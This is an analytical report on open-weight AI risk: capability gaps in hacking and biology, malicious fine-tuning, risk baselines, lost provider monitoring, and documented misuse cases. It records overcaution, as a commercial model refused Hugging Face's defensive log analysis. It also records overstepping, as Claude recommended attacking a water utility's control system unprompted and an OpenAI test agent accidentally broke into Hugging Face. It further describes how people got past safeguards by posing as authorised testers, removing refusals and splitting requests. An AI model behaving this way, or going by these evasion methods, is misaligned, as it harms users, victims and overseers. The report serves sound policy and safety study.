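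In biology, a smaller share of documents covers the most dangerous details, so a filter has a clearer target. But vaccine researchers need some of those documents, and even an accurate filter removes a lot of harmless text. Suppose 100,000 of 100 million documents are dangerous, and a filter catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would remove 99,000 dangerous documents and 999,000 harmless ones, and would miss 1,000 dangerous ones.

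Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models combine scattered information into conclusions that no single document states. So even if a developer removes from the training data every text that describes a dangerous method, a capable model might reconstruct the method from the textbooks that remain. More capable models will probably be better at this, and nobody knows whether they will need much stricter filters.

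To get around the overlap, Proud and Fram suggest disrupting a model's ability to connect the many steps of a dangerous project. Most of the steps are harmless on their own, so this may be easier than erasing each fact. They have not tested the idea yet.

For now, removing dangerous abilities looks most promising for narrow scientific subjects and least promising for hacking. This is a problem because published attack software led to serious harm within weeks, while biological attacks still require laboratory skills that models have done little to teach.

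### Removing a web page and removing an ability

Training spreads a model's knowledge of a subject such as virology across billions of weights that the model also uses for other subjects, so edits to remove that knowledge damage related abilities. Removal is also harder to verify than deleting a web page, because no test can cover every question and every attack. A web page, by contrast, keeps its text in one place, so the host can delete it without harming the rest of the site, and anyone can check that it is gone.

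A developer has to remove a dangerous ability before publishing the weights, when it may not yet be clear which abilities will cause trouble. A later version can leave the ability out, but the earlier one stays in circulation. A web host, by contrast, can take down a page after someone has misused it, and although copies survive, the page becomes harder to find.

A developer can filter all bomb-making texts out of a model's training data at once, which is an advantage over taking down web pages. In 1997, the US Department of Justice found far too many such texts for anyone to take down one by one. But the texts remain on the web, where a user can find them and give them to the model. Filtering also affects only that developer's model, and anyone who wants the missing ability can download a rival model that still has it.

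## How soon dangerous abilities reach downloadable models

The time a developer gains by leaving a dangerous ability out of its model depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. A British government body has measured this gap for hacking. The evidence for biology is thinner, and much of it comes from developers testing their own models.

### Matching open models to older closed ones

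In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills. AISI tests an open-weight model, finds the earlier closed model with the most similar scores, and counts the months between the two releases.

One cybersecurity test has 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally require more than ten years in the field. Each model gets five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which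 was five months older.

The other test is a complete 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest alone. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI concludes that open-weight models trail the leading closed models in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the leading closed model even at its release.

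AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models. Four months is about twice as long as hospitals had to install the Windows patch before WannaCry, and many still didn't install it. The hospitals had only one known flaw to fix, whereas a model that is good at hacking may find many.

### What a gap in months leaves out

The simulated networks have no staff or software defending them, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI has only a few such networks, so it gives more weight to the narrow tasks. When a model gets stuck, the test can't show whether it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly. It warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects, including biology, from these results.

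The lag in months also describes only how long the abilities of February's closed models took to reach a downloadable model, and the abilities of today's closed models may take more or less time. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI says it cannot predict from its results whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

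A shorter gap in months does not have to mean a smaller gap in ability, because the closed models may be improving faster. AISI measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete reliably, using the time a human expert would need. If that length doubles at a steady rate, then:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(gap in months ÷ months per doubling)

According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of tasks models can handle was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. If open models trail closed ones by one doubling time, closed models can handle tasks twice as long at either rate. At the faster rate, a gap of four to seven months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

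The newer estimate also covers 2025, so we can't conclude from the two figures that progress sped up between them. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did better than even the faster trend predicted. Defenders may therefore have less time before each ability becomes downloadable, but still have access to much better tools than attackers who rely on open models.

### Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

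Closed models had first completed one of AISI's simulated attacks only about three months earlier. Mythos Preview was the first to do so and GPT-5.5 the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Kimi K3 was still much less reliable than the closed models available when it came out.

Kimi K3 was further behind the best closed models at writing exploits. CAISI tested each model on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The test gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. These results are preliminary, and the agencies could run only a few tests because of the way Moonshot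 hosted the model.

The security-testing company Irregular ran Kimi K3 on its own hardware and also found it ahead of GLM-5.2. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long attack scenarios that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one. Kimi K3 made some progress on a harder set, which involves finding unknown flaws in real software, but produced no confirmed result.

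### What an attack costs

AISI also compared costs. In its main comparison, each model could use up to 100 million tokens per run on the simulated network. AISI counted only the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| What the money buys | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One network run | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| One network run | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
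| One narrow task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The price of one Opus run would pay for about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repeated runs help if the model sometimes succeeds, but are of little use if it always gets stuck at the same step. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of success, ten independent runs have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success. On a real network, however, each failed attempt could alert the defenders.

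The figures use developers' advertised prices for their own services. Someone who runs the weights privately pays for hardware instead, which could cost more or less per run.

### The gap in biology

The non-profit SaferAI is one of the few independent groups that have compared open and closed models in biology in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks. The hacking result roughly agrees with AISI's. SaferAI's finding also suggests that the gap has narrowed since the research group Epoch AI put the general lag at six months to a year, an estimate that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* repeats.

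GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Comparing release dates does not account for this difference. If closed models reliably refuse to help someone, an open-weight model may be the first that does, even though a better closed model has existed for months.

### Worst-case testing before release

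Because refusal training is easy to undo, OpenAI tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls this malicious fine-tuning.

The researchers imagined an attacker who had expert staff and more than a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then trained one version in biology, where it learned to search the web better and find mistakes in laboratory instructions. They trained another version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text.

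For biology, the researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was still far worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

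The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over the other open models, because only gpt-oss received the extra training and an attacker could have improved the others too. When the researchers compared the unmodified gpt-oss with the other models, at least one of them scored as well or nearly as well on most tests.

For hacking, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, and the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. None of the models could complete any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from wasting time on slow operations, misusing tools and stopping too early, problems that have little to do with security.

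OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release the model. They support two separate arguments for release. The first is that the model stayed below a fixed limit. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and the modified gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall. The second is that similar open-weight models were already available, so one more would add little.

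The argument from a fixed limit holds regardless of what rivals publish, but only if o3 was below that limit. There was little room for error, because OpenAI had recently begun treating ChatGPT Agent, another of its closed products, as "High" in biology.

The findings are now out of date. Within a year of the gpt-oss release, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, although not on the networks OpenAI used. The method is still useful because a developer can repeat it with each new model, but it cannot establish the worst case. The researchers note that they had little training data, used simple tools, and did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers also have no release date to meet, and can use methods that nobody knew at the time of the test.

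### Thirteen open models in November 2026

A more recent comparison comes from Reflection, the company where Proud and Fram work. It released its first open-weight model, Beam, which has about 500 billion parameters, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, on four sets of biology questions from SecureBio.

| Subject | Human experts | Beam | Best of the 13 |
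|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | 52% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | Beam, 61% |

The human figures are only a rough guide, because on two of the tests experts answered a selection of questions that suited their specialities, while the models answered all of them. Even so, the differences are large. The weakest of the 13 models in the newer comparison scored 48.3 percent on human pathogens, more than 17 points above the experts. In August 2025, the best models had come within five points of experts on one of OpenAI's biology tests.

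Reflection did not include closed models, so the table cannot show how far open models lag behind them. Answering questions is also different from doing laboratory work, where models have so far helped beginners much less.

Despite these scores, Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons. It gives this rating when a model neither shifts the balance between attackers and defenders nor materially adds to the threats from comparable open-weight models. Reflection justifies the rating largely by arguing that other open-weight models can already do what Beam does. By that reasoning, a model that answered every question correctly could also be rated "Limited" if an equally good one were already available.

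Reflection also had 20 people without a science background plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero, and one person earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. The low scores are mildly reassuring, but the trial had no internet-only control group, so it could not measure how much more the models help than the web alone.

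The two strongest models in Reflection's comparison solved 31 of 50 hacking challenges from Irregular. Only one model solved the single expert-level challenge. Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for hacking too, again partly because its abilities resembled those of other open-weight models.

### When small steps add up

Critics object to comparing each model's risk with that of the previous release, because small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether their baseline is fixed, such as the technology of 2023, or is updated to include the most dangerous models already available.

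Closed developers use moving baselines too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of 13 organisations and found that at least six consider risk relative to competitors' models. The paper warns that the least careful company could set the standard for everyone. The problem is worse with open weights, because a reckless release stays in the baseline permanently.

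The reply is that releasing a model causes no extra harm if attackers can already download an equally capable one, and that withholding it only deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. Anthropic and OpenAI use similar reasoning in their policies to explain when they might relax safeguards. OpenAI adds that it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than those of the competitor that prompted it.

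We can test both arguments with an invented example. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a certain crime each year, and ten succeed using the web alone. Developers may release any model that raises the number of successes by no more than 10 percent over the best open-weight model available. The first ten releases each raise it by the full 10 percent, and the eleventh matches the tenth.

| Situation | Successes per year | Rise over previous release | Rise over web alone |
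|---|---|---|---|
| Web alone | 10 | – | – |
| After release 1 | 11 | 10% | 10% |
| After release 5 | 16 | 10% | 61% |
| After release 10 | 26 | 10% | 159% |
| After release 11 | 26 | 0% | 159% |

Every release passes, yet successes rise from 10 to 26. The reply holds for release 11, which changes nothing, but it does not answer the objection, because releases 1 to 10 each added something.

Stating the limit as a percentage makes the slippage worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a small percentage increase in a common harm can be worse than the same percentage increase in a rare one. In the example, a 10 percent limit allows one extra success at release 1 but more than two at release 10.

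Real tests may not detect small gains from one model to the next. On a 100-question test, a model that gets about 60 percent right has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. A three-point gain over the previous model could easily be chance, but five such gains in a row would add up to 15 points. Giving all the models the same questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The claim that an equally capable model adds no harm also depends on how people use models. Williams and colleagues say it holds only if attackers know about the existing model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from combining it with the new one. The table assumes that all 1,000 people use the best model available. If only 500 could run release 10, because it needs expensive hardware, and the rest used the web, there would be 18 successes a year. If release 11 had the same abilities but ran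 on an ordinary computer, and 800 people used it, the number would rise to about 23, even though a test of ability alone would show no change.

A fixed limit prevents the slow drift. If no release could raise successes to more than 50 percent above the web-only figure, release 5 would fail. But one developer cannot enforce such a limit on the others. Release 5 adds about 1.5 successes a year, so if its developer holds it back and a rival publishes an equivalent three months later, the delay prevents only about 0.4 successes. Tse and colleagues also note that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

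Every developer can make that calculation, and it makes restraint look pointless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies which count their competitors' expected releases may all behave recklessly because each expects the others to. If all the developers in the example stopped after release 4, they would prevent about 11 successes a year compared with release 10, though none of them could do so alone.

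## What is lost when a model runs offline

When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer can't supervise how they use it. How much this reduces safety depends on how well companies supervise their closed models and how many people can run a capable model in private.

### What a provider can do

The provider of a closed model can log requests, block dangerous ones with classifiers, ban customers, fix faults and withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company used such measures against hackers, propagandists, fraudsters and weapons developers between December 2025 and August 2026.

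In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could help chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread and evade immunity, and they planned to do the work at a military institute. The company's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. They banned the accounts and shared their findings with other AI companies and with governments.

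Another researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. Someone with downloaded weights can keep using a model after its developer retires it.

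Anthropic found groups using Claude to write software for rockets and armed drones, and has introduced new classifiers to detect work on explosives and weapons. A correction like this reaches every customer at once, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the old version after a safer one is released.

### Hosted, rented and private use

Many people who use an open-weight model send requests to a company that runs it for them, and that company can do most of what Anthropic does. Others install the model themselves on rented servers or their own machines.

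| | Closed model | Open model on a hosted service | Open model on rented servers | Open model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read requests | Provider | Hosting company | Normally only the user | Only the user |
| Who can filter them | Provider | Hosting company | User | User |
| Who can cut off access | Provider | Hosting company, though others may offer the same model | Server company, if it learns of misuse | Nobody |
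| Records held by others | Requests and account details | Requests and account details | Payments, machines rented, data traffic | At most a record of the download |

A company that hosts a model has less control than the table suggests, because a customer it bans can take the same requests to a competitor running the same weights. A company that only rents out servers usually knows who is paying and for which machines, but has no routine reason to look at what a customer's software is doing. It can still close an account after a complaint, and the police can ask it to preserve a disk.

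Some models run on private computers can be reached from the internet. In SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, security researchers scanned the internet for 293 days and found 175,000 publicly accessible computers running Ollama, a free program for using downloaded models. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they were in 130 countries, on both cloud and home networks, and that a little over 30 percent were in China. Nearly half of the computers were set up so that the model could use other software, for example to run code.

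A stranger who finds such a machine could use it without a provider watching, and any trace would lead to the owner. About 23,000 of the machines accounted for most of the activity, so many of the others were probably online only briefly. The scan did not measure how many people run models on computers that outsiders can't reach.

### Who can run what

The main obstacle to running a large model privately is memory. The weights take up roughly:

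memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which usually makes it a little less accurate. The table compares the formula with published requirements for Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models from Google, and for Kimi K3. The Kimi figure is an estimate made shortly before the weights came out. It comes from *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide by vLLM, a project that makes software for running models.

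| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Formula | Published requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 4 | 6 GB | 6.7 GB |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 16 | 24 GB | 26.7 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 4 | 15.5 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | about 1,680 GB |

The formula leaves out working memory, which grows with the length of the conversation. UVA Research Computing's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* lists a total of 8 GB for the older Gemma 3 12B, stored at 4 bits, with a conversation of about 4,000 tokens, and 32.8 GB with one of 128,000. Long tasks, such as searching a large program for flaws, therefore need more memory than short questions.

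Google designed Gemma 4 12B to run on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, according to Ars Technica's *Google's new Gemma 4 12B model* (2026). Many gaming computers can run it too. TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026) reports that 36 percent of surveyed users of the games shop Steam had a graphics card with at least 16 GB in July 2026, while 47 percent had 8 GB or less. Gamers own better graphics cards than most people, but their computers are still ordinary household machines.

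Almost none of them can run Kimi K3. Its download is about 1.56 terabytes, larger than the formula predicts because Moonshot stored some of the weights with more bits, according to a user's post titled *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*. vLLM recommends at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or two servers with eight H200 chips each.

Kimi K3 can also run slowly on cheaper hardware. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, another user's post, proposes an older second-hand server with a lot of ordinary memory. This could work because the model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. At 4 bits per parameter, the server has to read about 52 GB per token. If its memory can deliver around 400 GB a second, it produces at most eight tokens a second. That is tolerable for a short answer, but a task that needs a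 million output tokens would take about a day and a half.

Anyone can download the strongest open-weight models, but few people can run them well in private. Renting chips is much easier. At $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips cost $48 an hour, which a criminal group or a determined individual could afford. Renting leaves a record with the server company, although a stolen payment card may make that record useless.

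The hardware barrier delays private use more than it prevents it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best closed models from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models of any size were four months behind the best closed ones. If both figures hold, an ability reaches a good gaming computer about two to eight months after it first becomes downloadable. This is a rough guess, because the estimates come from different years and use different tests.

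### What was already true of the web

Someone who looks up dangerous material online may leave traces with an internet provider, a search engine and the company that hosts the site. The host can also delete the page, the search engine can stop listing it, and the internet provider can block the site. People who know how to hide their connection can avoid some of this, but many don't bother.

These measures don't affect files that people have already saved, such as the first files for printed guns. Like a downloaded set of model weights, a bomb manual on a memory stick can't be recalled and can be used in private.

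Open-weight models reduce how often a person has to go back online. A reader whose manual leaves out a step has to search again or ask someone, and each attempt may leave another trace. A model's user can download one file and then ask any number of follow-up questions offline, about any subject. The download itself reveals very little. If 300 of the roughly 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b were for criminal purposes, only one in 10,000 entries on a list of those downloads would point to a criminal. A visit to a page about a particular explosive is a better lead, even though most visitors are probably curious.

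An offline model is the first widely available source that can answer questions and adapt to the user with nobody else present. A saved manual is private but can't answer questions. A forum member or an extremist coach can answer them but may be an informant. A closed model can also answer them, but its provider may be watching.

Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counterterrorism research centre, worries even more about the encouragement a model can give than about the information. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, he describes how models with their refusals removed cheerfully praise a plan to build a bomb, and he imagines the effect on someone who has no one else to talk to. People on an extremist forum may be just as encouraging, but one of them might report the plan. Hunter's concern is plausible, though it rests on demonstrations,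 not measurements of how such models affect people.

In the same article, a programmer who develops software for removing models' refusals told the American broadcaster NPR that AI is just a tool for finding and processing information, like a search engine. The comparison works for many factual questions, but the company that owns a search engine can keep records and remove results, and running a model offline avoids both.

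### How much monitoring achieves

The loss matters less if closed providers miss most misuse or can't stop the people they catch. Anthropic's cases contain evidence of both problems.

Bans often don't last. The operator of the platform for life scientists returned within days and was soon using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. Some of the platform's traffic passed through a service that kept no record of what customers wrote, so Anthropic had less to examine.

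Others used real customers' accounts. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using stolen keys, the codes that give software access to a paid account. The activity appeared to Anthropic to come from the keys' owners.

Some misuse is hard to recognise from any one request. The operators of more than 20 dating apps used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons divided its work among many sessions to conceal its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Because Claude is a closed model, Anthropic was able to ban the group, but by then the group had built simulation software that works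 without Claude.

Even enormous misuse can continue for months. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which it says was secretly using Claude's answers to train its own Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic moved to another group. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has an interest in presenting closed models as both threatened and well guarded, but this case reflects poorly on its defences.

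The best evidence that safeguards work is Anthropic's account of an attempt by staff at Z.AI to copy the hacking skills of its Fable model. Anthropic says the staff found that the safeguards spoiled their results, so they continued with Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they considered less protected. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with Fable or its sister model Mythos, which could mean either that the safeguards worked or that hacking went undetected.

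A list of detected cases can't show how many a provider missed. Suppose a provider finds 40 harmful operations in a year. If it catches 80 percent of them, it has missed ten, and if it catches 10 percent, it has missed 360. Its annual report would list the same 40 operations either way. Outside investigators can find some of the missed cases. Anthropic discovered one Russian influence operation, in the Central African Republic, only after a tip from a group that tracks the Wagner mercenary organisation. Comparing outsiders' findings with the provider's would be more informative than counting banned accounts. If outsiders independently found 20 operations and the provider already knew about five, it would probably be catching about a quarter of operations of that kind.

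Monitoring probably works best against people who make little effort to avoid it. Spies and organised criminals already use false identities, stolen API keys and several models at once. One Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report connected his targeting software to a model on his own network while also using Claude, and Anthropic could see only what he asked Claude. Offline use gives such people some extra secrecy, but it makes a bigger difference to an impulsive or careless person who would otherwise have typed a plan into a monitored service. But that person is less likely to have the hardware to run the strongest models.

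### Logs as evidence

Records can help the police even when they come too late to prevent a crime. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said a week later that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings about harmful or illegal activities.

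The questions helped investigators reconstruct his preparations, but did not lead anyone to stop him. They also don't prove that he needed ChatGPT. If he had used an offline model, OpenAI would have had no record of the questions. The police might still have found the conversation on his computer, unless he had deleted or encrypted it.

Search histories are useful in the same way. In December 2025 a Massachusetts jury convicted Brian Walshe of murdering his wife, after prosecutors presented internet searches about disposing of a body. Investigators recovered searches from the family's devices, so evidence can survive without a provider's help. But a provider's copy is out of the suspect's reach, and investigators can ask for it before they find the device.

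Warnings before an attack matter more than evidence gathered afterward. In the American bomb cases, more attacks would have succeeded if the authorities had stopped 60 percent of plots instead of 80 percent than if every bomber had been given perfect instructions. Nobody knows how many of those arrests depended on online traces, and purchases, boasts and suspicious relatives can still give warning when a plotter uses a model offline.

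### What privacy protects

Most reasons for running a model offline are legitimate. A hospital can summarise patients' records without sending them to another company, and a journalist can search leaked documents without exposing a source. AISI adds that private hosting gives users a dependable model that no provider can change or discontinue.

Security teams have similar needs. In the summer of 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing accidentally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face tried to analyse records of the attack with a commercial model, but the model refused. The company then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so no passwords or other sensitive data left the company. In The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that this shows how open-weight models make defence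 easier. The incident illustrates the benefit, but one case isn't enough to establish whether defenders gain more than attackers.

Using an open-weight model through its developer's own service does not guarantee privacy. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, and that DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers' requests. Those customers thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek models. The requests included passwords for a Russian government database and details of a Chinese police surveillance system. If the people who sent this material had run DeepSeek's weights on their own machines, Anthropic would not have seen it.

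## Documented misuse so far

Victims of a break-in rarely learn whether the intruder used a language model, let alone which one. Most of the detailed evidence comes from servers that hackers left open to the internet, where security companies found records of their requests to language models. These records show heavy use of closed models, some use of open-weight models, and one clear case of a hacker who turned to offline models because hosted ones refused to help.

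### Four groups that relied mainly on Claude

In October 2026 CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that had used AI agents between May and August and had left their servers exposed. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run programs and work through a task by itself. The groups used mostly Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article.

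A group working in Spanish and English targeted Argentine healthcare and broke into at least 15 organisations. It used DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of Claude. CrowdStrike saw evidence that the group stole medical records and login details from at least one of the organisations. A Chinese-speaking group broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia, mainly with Claude Opus 4.8, which it accessed through a Chinese intermediary. A Russian-speaking group seemed to want money. The least skilled group, which worked in Indonesian, broke into several Indonesian government sites and one in Bangladesh.

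All four got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security tests. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told WIRED that they used no new exploits. They used AI to quickly attack many organisations that had fixable weaknesses. Skilled people with ordinary tools could have done the same work, but more slowly.

The models may have done more for the two less skilled groups. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports CrowdStrike's conclusion that engineering complexity was not the main barrier to running such a campaign at scale, since both groups broke into "numerous organizations" with simple software. But there is no record of what they could do without a model, so nobody can calculate how much the models helped them.

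Other hackers also got help from closed models. Lawfare describes one who used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in more than 1,000 sessions. GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy, and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's security researchers studied records other hackers had accidentally exposed and found that those hackers also used mostly closed models.

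The best example of a model supplying expertise that an attacker lacked also involves closed models. In early 2026, someone who knew nothing about industrial control systems used Claude and GPT models against Mexican government organisations, including a water utility in Monterrey. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) reports that Claude identified a control system on the utility's network without being asked and recommended attacking it, but the attempt failed.

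### The hacker who settled on DeepSeek

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai who had set up several AI tools and settled on DeepSeek. He used it through DeepSeek's own hosted service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* dates the findings to 30 July 2026.

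The hacker's agent chose targets, looked for published exploits and tried them without further instructions. Every attack it ran by itself failed, because the targets required a login or lacked a setting that the exploit needed. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

Unit 42's claim that the agent did hundreds of hours of analysis in minutes seems exaggerated. In the campaign it describes, the agent sampled about 100 computers from a list of 25,209, checked roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable software. An ordinary scanning program can check 40 computers just as quickly. More unusually, the agent abandoned one unpromising product and picked another without asking anyone. Unit 42 plausibly adds that the attacks would have worked on targets with weaker settings, but an ordinary scanner would have found those targets too.

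Unit 42 believes he chose DeepSeek because it had few safety controls, and that controls on Western models deterred him. OpenAI confirmed part of this, saying that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account it links to the campaign before Unit 42 contacted it. There is much less evidence about Claude, because the ten entries Unit 42 recovered contain little besides connection tests. They cannot show that Claude refused to help him.

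The case is better evidence about lenient providers than about open weights, because DeepSeek could have read his requests and closed his account, as OpenAI did. But if DeepSeek had been stricter, he might just have moved to another company hosting the same model.

### Refusals that sent an attacker offline

The case that depended most clearly on open weights became known in November 2026. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one person in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities and emergency services. The operator stole medical and personal data, and Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency service providers.

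The operator used hosted commercial models to help build the system, but they repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses or break in. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and responded with lectures about the law. The operator then switched to models modified not to refuse and ran them on local hardware.

The local models were less effective, and the operator's hardware limited what they could do. The agents made frequent mistakes and produced more information than one person could handle. They had instructions not to bother the operator, and passed over a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task.

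The hosted models' refusals therefore made the attacker less effective but did not stop the attacks. A more persuasive attacker might not have needed to go offline. Several commercial models asked for proof that the work was legal, and Acronis does not know how they would have responded to a forged document. The attacker also used free security-testing programs, which may have achieved some of the breaches with little help from a model.

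### Spies, insurers and malware

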